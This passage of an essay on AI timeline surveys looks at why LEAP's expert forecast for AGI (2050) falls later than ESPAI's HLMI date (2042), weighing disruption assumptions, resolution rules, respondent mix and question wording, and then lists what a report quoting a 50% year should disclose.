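The remaining factors could close the gap, but their size is unknown. One is the chance of a disruption, which ESPAI tells its respondents to ignore and LEAP's panelists presumably take into account. Portfolio reports only the 50% year for 2024, so we estimate how large this chance would have to be from ESPAI's 2023 curve, which took 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%. If the 2024 curve has the same shape and rises steadily, it reaches about 57.4% by LEAP's unconditional date. A 13% chance of a disruption that permanently rules out HLMI would lower that to 50% (50 / 57.4 ≈ 0.87), moving ESPAI's date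 from 2042 to LEAP's. The actual chance would have to be higher, because the curve rises faster at first and most disruptions would only delay HLMI.

LEAP's resolution rule might matter as much. If panelists expect the first system that meets the definition to exist eight years before most of the panel accepts it, their forecast of 2050 implies a system in 2042. Eight years seems long for a product that anyone can buy and test, but panelists could keep arguing over a few occupations in which it was unconvincing. Companies might also wait before selling a system. The Institute could measure the expected delay by asking panelists when a suitable system will exist and when most of them will agree that it does.

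Differences between the respondents don't obviously explain the reversal. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between its groups of experts in the first three waves. Those waves didn't include the AGI question, so the economists could still have made LEAP's date later. To check this, the Institute would have to publish the 2026 dates for computer scientists alone. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, which is also later than ESPAI's date, so the reversal isn't limited to the experts.

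The wording may be the most important difference. LEAP asks about "every primarily non-physical occupation", which is closer to ESPAI's FAOL question than to its HLMI question. LEAP's date of 2050 is 48 years before ESPAI's FAOL date of 2098, as expected for an easier milestone. The dates are therefore in the wrong order only when LEAP's is compared with the one for HLMI. If thinking about occupations reminds researchers of work that is hard to automate, LEAP's question should have some of that effect too. In the same wave, the Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. If that question came before the one about dates, it would also have reminded them of obstacles.

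If ESPAI's respondents took "human workers" to mean average workers, HLMI would not entail LEAP's AGI, even with AGI treated only as an ability. A later date for AGI than for HLMI could then be coherent.

The dates 2042 and 2050 therefore don't show that LEAP's experts are eight years more pessimistic than conference authors. The definitions alone don't explain the gap either, since on the usual reading they should produce a gap in the opposite direction. The next ESPAI wave could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving a random third of its respondents LEAP's definition of AGI, without the panel vote, in place of HLMI or FAOL.

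### What to state beside a 50% year

Polling organisations already expect their members to publish the exact wording, the dates and a description of the sample. Timeline surveys need a few additions, because their results depend on conditions and calculations that ordinary polls don't have. A report that quotes a 50% year should state:

- the definition, including any cost limit and whether it covers physical work, and not only the label
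- what respondents had to assume, such as no disruption to science or arrival before 2100
- whether the date is for ability, sale, use or a panel's agreement
- whether respondents gave years, probabilities or a mixture
- whether the year is the middle respondent's or comes from an aggregate curve, and what the analysts did with "never" and "already here"
- who the respondents were, how many of them answered this particular question, and the response rate
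- the month in which they answered
- an early and a late point on the curve, such as the 10% and 90% years, and how much individuals differed
- the date for any nearly equivalent milestone in the same survey.

A writer could fit much of this into two sentences, as in this example for LEAP: "In April and May 2026, the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that a system on the market outperforms nine in ten professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065."
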